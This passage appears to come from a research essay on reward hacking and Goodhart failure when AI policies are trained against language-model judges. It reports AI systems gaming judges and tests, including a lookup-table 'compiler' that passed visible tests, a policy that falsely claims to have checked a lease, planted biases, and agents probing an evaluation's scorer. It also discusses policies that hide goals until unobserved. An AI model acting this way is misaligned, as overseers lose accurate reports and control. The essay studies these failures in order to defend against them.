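A model with 70 billion parameters can surely recognize that an empty answer solves nothing, so some feature of the text, rather than a lack of understanding, must trigger these errors. These judges were all checking correctness, so it remains unknown whether judges of moral value approve empty replies as readily. The much lower error rate for o1 suggests that reasoning before a verdict helps, but policies trained against judges that reason have still learned outputs that fool even the gold judge.

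### A policy that waits

*Goodhart Taxonomy* connects adversarial failure to the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own ends once it is too strong for people to stop. In Garrabrant's version, the true goal V is doing what people want forever. The proxy U is doing what people want in the training cases, where the AI lacks the power to take over, and the AI's own goal W is whatever it wants to do with the universe. An AI that understands its situation has reason to score well until training ends.

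This is a pure case of adversarial misalignment. It differs from everything in Egashira and colleagues' experiments because the judge need not make any mistakes. Every reply in training can be as good as it looks, with X equal to zero throughout, so even a judge with perfect values and all the facts about each reply would give the AI full marks. The developer's mistake is to conclude from those scores that the policy will keep behaving this way.

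Garrabrant suggested only two defenses against this problem, both limited. The first was to keep the measure secret, as when a company doesn't tell its employees how it evaluates them. He thought this might work against an adversary of ordinary intelligence but doubted that it would work against a superintelligent one. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in training, because every score reveals something about the judge. The second was to choose a measure so simple, and optimize it so hard, that an adversary has no room to influence the result. This invites extremal failure, and he stressed that it was not a good plan.

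There is little evidence about goals in current systems. The nearest real case comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, their main goal seemed to be understanding the evaluation's scorer. These agents evidently had part of what strategic exploitation requires, since they reasoned about how they would be graded and acted on their conclusions.

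That is much weaker evidence that the agents had a goal opposed to their developers' goals. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, so they could pass only by cheating, and training on scores would be expected to produce a desire to pass. On that reading, the case is a normal cobra effect. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. They may have shared an aim, or they may have been imitating the teamwork in human writing. METR warns that its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The scorer was also an automated check of hacking tasks, which is very different from a judge of values.

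### Skill without robustness

There is reason to expect attacks on the judge even without treacherous turns. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, observes that most plans for aligning an AI system use a second system, which it calls the helper, to train or check the first. A value judge is one such helper. If the helper supplies the reward and has exploitable errors, training rewards the main system for exploiting them. The essay notes that the "adversary" may be only the training algorithm.

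The essay rates several plans by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. When the helper supplies the reward, the ability is rated medium and the incentive high. A policy that learns by imitating examples has a low incentive because it isn't rewarded for fooling anyone, but imitation stops at about human performance. A helper that only inspects the finished system gives it no training signal to exploit. To fool the inspection, the system would need to understand its situation, have long-term objectives and succeed without practice. An inspector is therefore exposed mostly to strategic exploitation, while a judge used in training is also exposed to exploitation learned from the training signal.

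Even a very capable judge may still have exploitable errors. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The main one loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into a blunder over groups of stones arranged in a ring. The trick also works on other strong Go programs, and human experts can learn to use it without a computer's help.

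Go looked like a favorable case for robustness. The rules limit what an opponent can do on each turn, and resisting opponents is the whole purpose of the program. A novice can also learn how to avoid the blunder from a short explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore tested three ways to repair the weakness:

| Repair | Against the old attack | Against a newly trained attacker |
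|---|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions that show the trick | Never loses | Attacker won 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | Loses a few percent of games | Attacker won 81% of games |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | Loses 2.5% of games | Attacker won 78% of games |

In the first case, the new attacker used only a slight variation on the original trick and needed 8% of the computation spent on the defense. In the second, it needed less than 5%. Most of the reliable attacks were further versions of the ring, which a person would find similar and about equally easy to avoid. Even after many examples, KataGo had not learned the general idea.

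The repairs had some value. The 81% attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched eight times as much before each move, although another attacker still won 42% against a much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending in the alternating rounds, so they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe.

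Language-model judges show a similar pattern. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training the judges further on known trick inputs prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly approved between 9% and 31% of the time.

The comparison with Go is better evidence about judges than about policies. The attackers opposed KataGo because the researchers trained them to beat it, so their success isn't evidence about whether a policy would come to oppose its judge. It does show that a policy need not scheme or be more capable than the judge to exploit it. A search for high scores is enough, as in Goodhart's Curse. This weakens the hope that an excellent understanding of values will by itself make a judge robust.

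Two differences from the Go case favor the judge. The Go attackers played too badly to win without exploiting KataGo's flaws, whereas a policy that can write good replies can score well without tricking the judge. Also, a developer can explain a trick to a language model in a sentence, which is impossible with KataGo. A judge that understands the explanation may recognize variations that no list of examples would cover, but nobody has shown that it would recognize enough of them. FAR.AI acknowledges in its essay that more capable systems are often more robust, but its subjective guesses in 2023 were a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

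### Whether good judgments produce an opposed goal

Optimists can accept all of this and still doubt that the policy will have a rival goal. Training against a good judge rewards good replies millions of times, so the simplest thing for a policy to learn may be to give good advice. A policy that has learned this has no reason to look for the judge's errors. It may still pick up bad habits where the judge is wrong, but people can find those habits and train them away because the policy won't be concealing them.

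The strength of this reply depends on where the goal would come from. A policy whose goal is to help the user and one whose only goal is the judge's approval write equally good answers wherever the judge is right. Where the judge is wrong, the approval-seeking policy scores higher, so training favors it. Removing an exploitable error from the judge therefore also removes a reason for training to produce the wrong goal, so a better judge is useful even against this danger.

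The same argument doesn't cover a policy that already has an unrelated goal and behaves well to keep it. Its replies score the same as those of the policy that cares about the user. GRPO acts only on differences between scores, so it wouldn't push the policy towards such a goal or away from it. Whether the policy has such a goal would depend on earlier training or on which kinds of goals are easy for a network to learn, and the judge's scores contain no information about either.

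To narrow the disagreement, researchers could train a policy against a judge with a known weakness, then truthfully tell the policy that a judge with a different weakness will score its next replies. A policy that has only learned a habit should keep behaving the same way, while one that models its judge should adapt without further training. Fooling the new judge would be weak evidence of such modeling, because the convincing wrong answers in Zhou's experiments also fooled judges not used in training.

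Adapting to a new judge would show that the policy models judges, but its only goal might still be a high score. To find out whether it has another goal, researchers could look for cases where it chooses one output despite predicting that another would score higher, and check whether these choices serve the same end across different judges and tasks.

Researchers could test the optimists' reply most directly by planting a goal. They could train the advice policy to keep people in conversation, then train it against a good value judge until its replies look faultless, and finally give it convincing evidence that no one will read or score what it writes next. If it still settles the user's question about the loan, training against the judge has probably removed the goal. If it goes back to leaving her undecided, it has only learned when to hide the goal. The test fails if the policy infers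 that it may still be under test, which is more likely with a more capable policy.

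## The view that the judge's score should not be maximized

A policy that optimizes only for the judge's score has an incentive to find the judge's errors. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should therefore stop trying to build AI systems that aim for the highest rating an evaluator will give. His conclusion applies however good the evaluator's values are. People who accept it care more about limiting how hard any system optimizes against the judge than about improving the judge.

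### An agent that wants good ratings

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first he would behave the same either way. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and unwittingly gives higher ratings to plans that bring her son near the gym. If he cares about her ratings, he will start to favor those plans. As he gets smarter, he will find more flaws in her ratings, and eventually something unrelated to school that she rates absurdly highly. If he cares about working hard, he has no reason to exploit these flaws.

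Turner argues that simpler values would not solve the problem. Even if the evaluator only rated plans for making diamonds or planting flowers, the agent would still be searching for plans that fool it. His personal estimate, not based on experiments, was about 95% confidence that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent.

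He would rather give the AI the values themselves. An AI that cares about diamonds also compares plans, but it wants to avoid fooling itself, since that would leave it with fewer diamonds. He also thinks its values need not be perfect. For example, one pupil may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarizes a later essay in which he criticized the wider strategy of writing down very precisely what people want and then getting an AI to care about nothing else.

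Turner's argument concerns what the trained agent wants. He did not object to using an evaluator in training to instill good values. His argument therefore applies directly to a policy that has come to want the judge's approval, and to any system that searches for the highest-scoring plan. It applies less directly to GRPO, which makes highly rated answers more likely without necessarily producing a policy that cares about ratings.

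### Whether the alternative escapes the problem

Critics replied that any training signal is an evaluator of some kind. Developers need information about what is good to give an AI good values, and errors in that information do damage too. One critic described a boy who learns to value challenging work and keeps enrolling in harder courses as his grades fall. Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI for making diamonds may once reward it for holding a picture of diamonds up to the camera, and so teach it to want pictures. To prevent this, the developer needs an evaluator that can distinguish a picture from real diamonds.

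This reply seems right about training. If a value judge supplies the reward, its errors shape the policy whatever goals the policy ends up with. Turner can still claim that his alternative demands less of the judge. A training signal has to be right only about what the policy writes during training, while the evaluator of an agent that wants high ratings must withstand every plan the agent ever thinks of, even after it becomes more capable. His critics doubted that the difference is large, since an AI with good values could also damage those values as it becomes more capable. They added that an evaluator can have errors as long as the agent can't find them, and that the evaluator could examine all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

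Other critics worried that if searching for highly rated plans works well, developers who give it up may lose to those who don't. One critic pointed out that people fall into cults and strange ideologies even though they consider few plans. The same critic noted that charitable funders who receive proposals written to impress them try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner agreed that funders should do this, because the applicants already exist, but he would not design a system from scratch that contained such applicants.

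Turner made an exception for small sets of options. If people have already approved each plan on a short list, choosing the highest-rated one can't go badly wrong. The limits below are meant to preserve some of that safety when the list is too long to check.

### Quantilization

Best-of-n keeps the output with the highest score. Quantilization instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the starting policy's outputs. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting policy, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that policy's expected harm.

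With q = 0.01, selection can make a ruinous reply at most 100 times as likely. If one ordinary reply in a million would ruin the user, at most one selected reply in 10,000 would. This limit holds however bad the judge is, because the calculation doesn't depend on the scores being accurate. But if one ordinary reply in 50 is ruinous, the limit is 200%, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 100%.

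Best-of-100 has the same limit, since an output can't win unless it is among the 100 samples. If a developer draws 10,000 samples instead, the limit for best-of-n rises to 10,000 times, but quantilization at q = 0.01 keeps it at about 100 times by picking at random from the top 100.

Whether quantilization does better than maximization depends on the judge's errors. With the earlier judge whose error is normally distributed and as variable as the true value, the highest-scored of 10,000 outputs has an average true value of 2.72. A random pick from the top 1% averages 1.88, so quantilization gives up almost a third of the gain. With the judge that is exactly right except for overrating one output in 1,000 by 10 points, the highest-scored output averages about 1.50 and the random pick averages 2.43, because only a tenth of the top 1% is overrated.

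Turner doubted that developers could choose a suitable fraction and a suitable set of ordinary outputs. Gans's example with three answers shows why this is hard. The judge gives the highest score to the worst answer, which the starting policy produces 2% of the time.

| Fraction kept (q) | Limit on harm | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1 times | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.880 |
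| 0.1 | 10 times | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 20 times | 0.700 |
| 0.02 or less | 50 times or more | 0.400 |

Keeping the top half of the outputs works better than any KL penalty tried on the same example, but keeping the top 1% produces the worst answer every time. Quantilization therefore remedies extremal failure and rare, large errors, but does little about false evidence that is already common. If one ordinary reply in 100 falsely claims that the policy checked the lease, and the judge ranks those replies first, the top 1% consists entirely of replies with that false claim.

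The guarantee also weakens when an agent takes several actions. If the agent quantilizes three actions separately at q = 0.01, the limit becomes 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times the ordinary level, so the developer should apply the limit to the whole plan. If the policy already has its own goal, its ordinary outputs may serve that goal, and sampling from them offers no protection.

### KL penalties and early stopping

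Keeping the top 1% of outputs moves the distribution by a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. A KL penalty penalizes the average movement but doesn't limit individual outputs, which is why it can fail under the conditions of the theorem on heavy-tailed scores. With a bounded score, the penalty mainly guards against extremal failure by keeping the policy close to outputs on which people have tested the judge. It also limits real improvement. In Gans's example, average acceptability was lower with a penalty weight of 0.1 than with 0.05.

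Early stopping limits the same movement by ending training before the true value falls. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues' curve for the gold score, d(a − b·log d), peaks at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. From this formula we can calculate the price of stopping at the wrong time. Stopping at half the ideal distance keeps 85% of the possible gain, while going twice as far as the ideal keeps only 61%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop too soon rather than too late.

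The judge's score keeps rising after the true value peaks, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is also unreliable. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began exploiting six of them after anywhere from 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A decline in cheating isn't a reliable sign that it has ended, either. When policies could alter their own evaluator, some tried and failed, returned to honest work, and later succeeded in altering it.

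To decide when to stop training, developers need a measure other than the judge's score, such as human ratings of a sample or an automated audit of the run. Stopping early can then prevent extremal failure, and it can prevent causal failure if the policy hasn't yet learned the shortcut. But stopping early can't reveal a policy that behaves well until training ends.

### A second judge and a panel of nine

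The easiest extra measure is a second judge that plays no part in training. Comparing its scores with the training judge's is Garrabrant's correction for regressional failure, and it would also expose tricks that work only on the training judge. The correction works only to the extent that the two judges' errors are independent.

Gupta and Joshi's survey takes its claim that nine frontier judges carry about two votes' worth of information from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The nine models came from seven developers. Each one read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli calculated the correlation between the mistakes of every two judges, and the average, ρ, was 0.391.

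When k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges barely helps, because n can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes.

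The majority of the nine was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The result held on two other sets of inference questions and on a test of which of two replies is better, with between 1.99 and 2.48 effective votes. On these three tests the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, so replacing a good judge with a majority vote can cost accuracy as well as computation. (Finding the best judge requires known answers, which are scarce for moral questions.)

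Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between an Anthropic model and a Google model. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall from independent voting. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of that shortfall, except for one unstable method that did better on one test and worse on another. For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide four to six effective votes.

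The same correlation limits what a held-out judge can reveal. Suppose the first judge's error is again as variable as the true value. When it picks the best of 100 outputs, it overrates its pick by 1.77 on average. If a second judge's errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the first's, it will overrate the same output by 0.39 × 1.77, or 0.69, on average, so comparing the two scores reveals only 61% of the overstatement. With a correlation of 0.60, the comparison reveals 40%. Averaging several held-out judges makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the 0.69 if each shares that much of the first judge's error.

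These figures depend on the assumption that correlations between right-or-wrong mistakes carry over to graded scores. Kohli also used fixed questions that nobody had optimized to fool a judge, and none of them asked for a moral verdict. Training could make matters worse, since the wrong answers in Zhou's experiments became more convincing even to judges that weren't used in training. A held-out judge is still useful for detecting problems. If its scores fall while the training judge's rise, something has probably gone wrong. If both judges' scores rise, that is only weak evidence that training is working as intended.

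A second judge held back from training to warn of over-optimization stops being independent once its scores influence which policy the developer keeps. A developer who saves 20 versions of a policy and releases the one the second judge scores highest has optimized against both judges. And if the developer holds back the better of the two judges, they must train the policy with the worse one.

### Retraining the judge on new outputs

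Retraining the judge requires people or a trusted system to label the policy's latest outputs, but it doesn't require an independent judge. It directly remedies extremal failure because the judge learns from outputs that were unfamiliar to it. It also removes shortcuts that the labelers recognize, but it doesn't remove regressional error.

In the study of trick inputs described earlier, retraining prevented the collapses but didn't stop new attacks. Gupta and Joshi also report the judge's wrong approvals while the policy trained against it. The average over ten runs fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The median better represents an ordinary run, since a few disastrous runs seem to have inflated the average of 655.

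Retraining the judge is difficult mainly because it requires accurate labels. A labeler can see at once that an empty answer doesn't solve a mathematics problem, but can't tell a false claim about a lease from a true one without checking. If labelers approve false claims, retraining makes the judge score such claims higher. Retraining on known tricks could also make the judge reject good replies that resemble them, and the policy would then stop writing those replies.

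### Fixed checks beside the verdict

A simple program can catch some errors without a better verdict from the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026) draws this lesson from systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps whatever improves the score. In an early version, the optimizer replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Human experts' scores tended to be near 3, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions.

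The redesigned system applies a change only if the change passes a set of fixed checks and the judge approves it. The checks limit the size of each change, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output still has the right format. The system then keeps the change only if the measured pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before.

A frozen set of held-out cases gives a warning when results improve on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. The developers also plant cases that no honest system could pass. The idea came from an accident in which agents scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases by reading answers stored in files, including the answer to a case that made no sense. Without access to the files, the score was 68.1%.

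In roughly 50 rounds of changes, the fixed checks and the tests stopped 13. The judge had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The changes were to instructions rather than the model's weights, and there was no comparison run without the checks.

The same paper describes six attempts to improve a judge of code quality. The judge rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, and the developers counted how often it matched the reference score exactly.

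| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons required before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

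Only the last change produced more exact matches than the original guide. It kept the guide's wording but changed the order of the output, so the judge could no longer choose a number before justifying it. The paper concludes that a judge has to follow a constraint on its output, even though it might ignore an instruction.

That explanation is plausible, but the result is small. The gain over the original guide was three repositories, from one run of each version, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. The benefit may also not generalize. When Kohli prompted the nine judges to reason before answering, the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2% and the judges' mistakes became more alike. Zhou's much larger improvement came from a stricter constraint, which made the judge commit to its own solution before comparing.

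For the loan advice, a fixed check could compare the policy's claim to have read the lease with a record of the files it opened. This addresses causal failure because the policy can no longer raise its score just by making the claim. The check takes little compute. In one run that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recorded in full, writing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) and testing it took about 45 million, while the fixed checks took almost no compute. Fixed checks reduce performance when they reject good outputs. Two of the 13 rejected changes proposed more examples than the checks allowed, apparently because the optimizer's own instructions permitted more.

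A policy can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which a program checked whether a model labeled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the labels instead of finding the general rule, until the researchers used a checker that this shortcut couldn't satisfy. Similarly, if the developer checks the record of which files a policy opened, the policy could open the lease and never use what it says. The judge still has to assess whether the advice is good for the user.

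## Which forms grow worse as the policy becomes more capable

A more capable policy can find more ways to pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify, but it also needs them less because it can do more of that work. Which effect is stronger depends on the form of Goodhart failure and on what else changes as the policy improves.

### Pressure, capability and the gap

Optimization pressure, the policy's capability, and the gap between policy and judge tend to rise together, and people often treat them as one thing. Capability here means what the policy can do, including how good its best replies are and how well it predicts their effects. The gap is how much better the policy is than the judge at whatever the judge has to check.

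Optimization pressure, policy capability and the capability gap between policy and judge can vary separately. A developer who draws 10,000 replies from a small model and keeps the highest-scoring one applies heavy pressure to a weak policy. A single reply from a very strong model involves no selection, but it may contain a mistake that the judge can't detect. Replacing both policy and judge with better models raises capability and may leave the gap unchanged. Most experiments keep the judge fixed, so the gap grows with the policy's capability and the results can't separate their effects.

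Regressional failure depends directly on optimization pressure and only indirectly on the policy's capability. With normally distributed errors it grows slowly, and choosing the best-scored of 10,000 samples instead of 100 increases the score's overstatement of true value by only about half. Suppose a better policy writes replies of more even quality, so that the standard deviation of their true value falls from 10 points to 5, while the judge's error stays at 5. True value then accounts for 50% of the variance in scores instead of 80%. Picking the best-scored of 100 replies now gains about 9 points over the average reply instead of 22, and the chosen reply's score overstates its true value by about 9 points instead of 6. Even if all the replies are better than before, a judge that ranked a weak policy's replies well may be too noisy to rank a strong policy's reliably.

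Extremal failure should grow worse with capability, because optimization pressure pushes the policy towards the edge of the range of outputs it can produce, and a more capable policy has a wider range. A small model can't write a reply so persuasive that the user stops asking anyone else, however many samples the developer draws. Greater capability doesn't force a policy to the edge, though, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the larger of two policies did not over-optimize any sooner.

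Causal failure should become more likely as the policy becomes able to find more routes to a high score, since training needs only one. Suppose a judge has 20 exploitable errors, and the policy has an independent 5% chance of being able to trigger each one. The chance that it can trigger at least one is 64%. If a more capable policy has a 20% chance for each error, the chance of at least one rises to 99%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

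Adversarial failure requires a goal opposed to V and a good enough model of the judge. Greater capability doesn't supply the goal, but it can improve the model of the judge, which can change the policy's behavior suddenly. In the earlier example of the false claim about the lease, honesty scored higher only if investigators caught more than a quarter of the lies. If the share they would catch falls from 30% to 20% as the policy improves, its highest-scoring strategy switches from never lying to always lying. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts on theoretical grounds that closer scrutiny will uncover much less misbehavior once policies have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of their own circumstances, such as how people evaluate them.

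### When honest success becomes easier

These predictions leave out how well the policy would score without a hack. Training reinforces a hack only if it scores better than the policy's other replies, and a more capable policy's other replies score well.

Suppose the judge gives 0 or 1, an honest reply earns the 1 with probability h, and a hack that is still rare always earns it. The hack's advantage under GRPO is then about

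√((1 − h) / h)

A hack that always works has an advantage of 2.0 when honest replies succeed 20% of the time, and 0.23 when they succeed 95% of the time. This rise in capability cuts the advantage by nearly nine tenths, but no rise makes it negative. A hack that works less often than honest replies has a negative advantage and dies out, as the half-working error did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

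When a policy succeeds at nearly everything, developers give it harder tasks, which can unintentionally undo this protection. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method, DAPO, that drops any group of answers that all earned the same reward, because the policy learns nothing from such a group. This concentrates training on prompts where the policy still sometimes fails. Value judges with graded scores have another weakness, because a flattering reply can earn a 9 where an honest one earns an 8. The argument also doesn't apply to a policy with an opposed goal, which wouldn't count honest advice as a success.

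*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) varied capability and pressure separately. Programming agents were given 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, so the difference between the two pass rates shrank as capability rose. Longer search, a form of pressure, did not reliably shrink the difference and often made the worst cases worse.

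This result supports the honest-success argument, but the difference between pass rates also includes ordinary failures. A weak model may, without cheating, write a database that handles each command alone but not two together. Some agents clearly did cheat. One wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the answers to the visible tests, which is causal failure.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three small Qwen models hacked less often on difficult programming problems than on simpler ones, apparently because the hack was harder to carry out on the difficult ones. Task difficulty varied here, not any of the three quantities. Whether a more capable policy hacks more depends on how capability changes its odds of succeeding at the hack relative to its odds of succeeding honestly, and there is no general rule for which improves faster.

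### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see

Gupta and Joshi argue that a judge's error rate changes as the policy improves. One of their main pieces of evidence is a judge whose true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers grew stronger. The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and each then judged answers from all 15 without an answer key.

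When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same pattern in all three subjects. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. They found that weak models often make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models are more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

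The gap in this comparison varied with model capability, without optimization pressure, since nobody trained or selected the answers against the judge. The result bears mainly on extremal failure, because consistent reasoning helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the models are weak but largely stops helping when they are strong. It also means that a strong policy can already produce many convincing wrong answers at the start of training, which the judge may then reward.

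A judge can miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes and still approve fewer wrong answers. Suppose the weak model is right half the time and the strong one 90% of the time. The judge accepts 32% of the weak model's mistakes, so 16% of all the weak model's answers are wrong but accepted. It accepts 83% of the strong model's mistakes, but that is only about 8% of all the strong model's answers, so someone who simply wants good answers is better off with the strong model. At these acceptance rates, the judge approves fewer wrong answers from the strong model whenever that model makes fewer than about 39% as many mistakes as the weak one.

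Training fares worse because the learning signal J, which is 1 minus the false-positive and false-negative rates, cannot exceed the true negative rate. J is therefore at most 0.68 for the weak model and 0.17 for the strong one, so the strong model can learn much less from the judge, and a small bias can more easily outweigh the learning signal.

Faulty answer keys may account for part of the drop. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of a model's answers marked wrong were correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the software missed an equivalent answer. Such answers, which a judge should accept, probably make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used a second check to reduce this problem, and the errors that remain seem unlikely to explain most of the fall from 68% to 17%.

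Every model in the study also served as a judge, so the results give some idea of the effect of improving the judge too. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers. But GPT-4o's lead over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a judge narrowed when the answers came from strong models. Filtering strong models' answers raised their accuracy by no more than about 10 points with either judge. A much better judge can therefore help very little, although a judge as capable as the policy might still succeed, since the strongest models may have been better at mathematics than both judges.

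Gupta and Joshi note that the study measured judges outside training, and nobody has shown the same decline for judges with an answer key. Extending the finding to moral value is a further inference. A strong policy's bad advice about the loan would probably lack the contradictions that expose a weak policy's, but without an answer key for good advice, researchers would have trouble measuring how often a judge missed bad advice.

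### How long training takes to find a bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the study of eight planted biases mentioned in connection with early stopping, used the same policy and judge models throughout and let the optimization pressure grow. In its setup, called CHERRL, the policy was Qwen3-4B, and two copies of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B judged its answers. One copy scored each answer against a rubric. The other checked for a feature the researchers had chosen, such as self-praise, and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found one. The rubric score without the bonus served as the stand-in for V.

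The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step when the two scores had clearly diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also used an odds ratio to measure how the feature was related to success during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Auditing agent's estimate |
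|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical answers | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words | Medical answers | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| A fixed format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Medical answers | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

On each task, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the bias's feature was more closely correlated with success, because the feature spread as the policy learned to write successful answers. On both tasks, the bias it learned to exploit last did the most damage. The medical policy that learned self-praise finished with 36.1 on HealthBench, below its starting score of 42.8, while training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. A run that looks healthy after 400 steps may therefore still develop its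 worst failure later.

The policy never exploited two of the biases, one favoring a fixed format in medical answers and the other favoring blessings in instruction-following. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to find in the training time available. A policy that trained longer or wrote in more varied ways might have found them.

All six failures are causal, since the feature raised the score without improving the answer, and they happened although the judge was nearly seven times the size of the policy. A favorable gap gives no protection against a bias that the judge itself has. (The planted bonus imitates such a bias, so the experiment can't say how many of them a real judge has.)

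CHERRL used only one policy, but its results suggest that a more capable one would be faster to exploit a bias toward a feature that is hard to produce. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the fixed format only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. After hacking began, the format also spread much more slowly than the other features, and a larger bonus hardly sped it up. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that a policy too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it. Resistance to hacking doesn't depend only on size, however. In one study they describe, Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after training on data that included examples of it, while two Qwen models of roughly similar size did not.

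The auditing agent in the table's last column is a language model with tools for searching and analyzing a training log. It saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and combined scores, but not the separate rubric score or the planted bias. By comparing early answers with late ones, it detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined the log one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Such an audit can catch causal failures during training. But six runs is a small sample, and all of them contained hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

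### Sudden changes without an adversary

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found early evidence that behavior can change abruptly as capability grows. They trained agents on nine flawed reward functions in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulation. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

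In one of the sudden cases, the agent controlled cars joining a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic instead of the average commute time. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck. This is causal failure, and a developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

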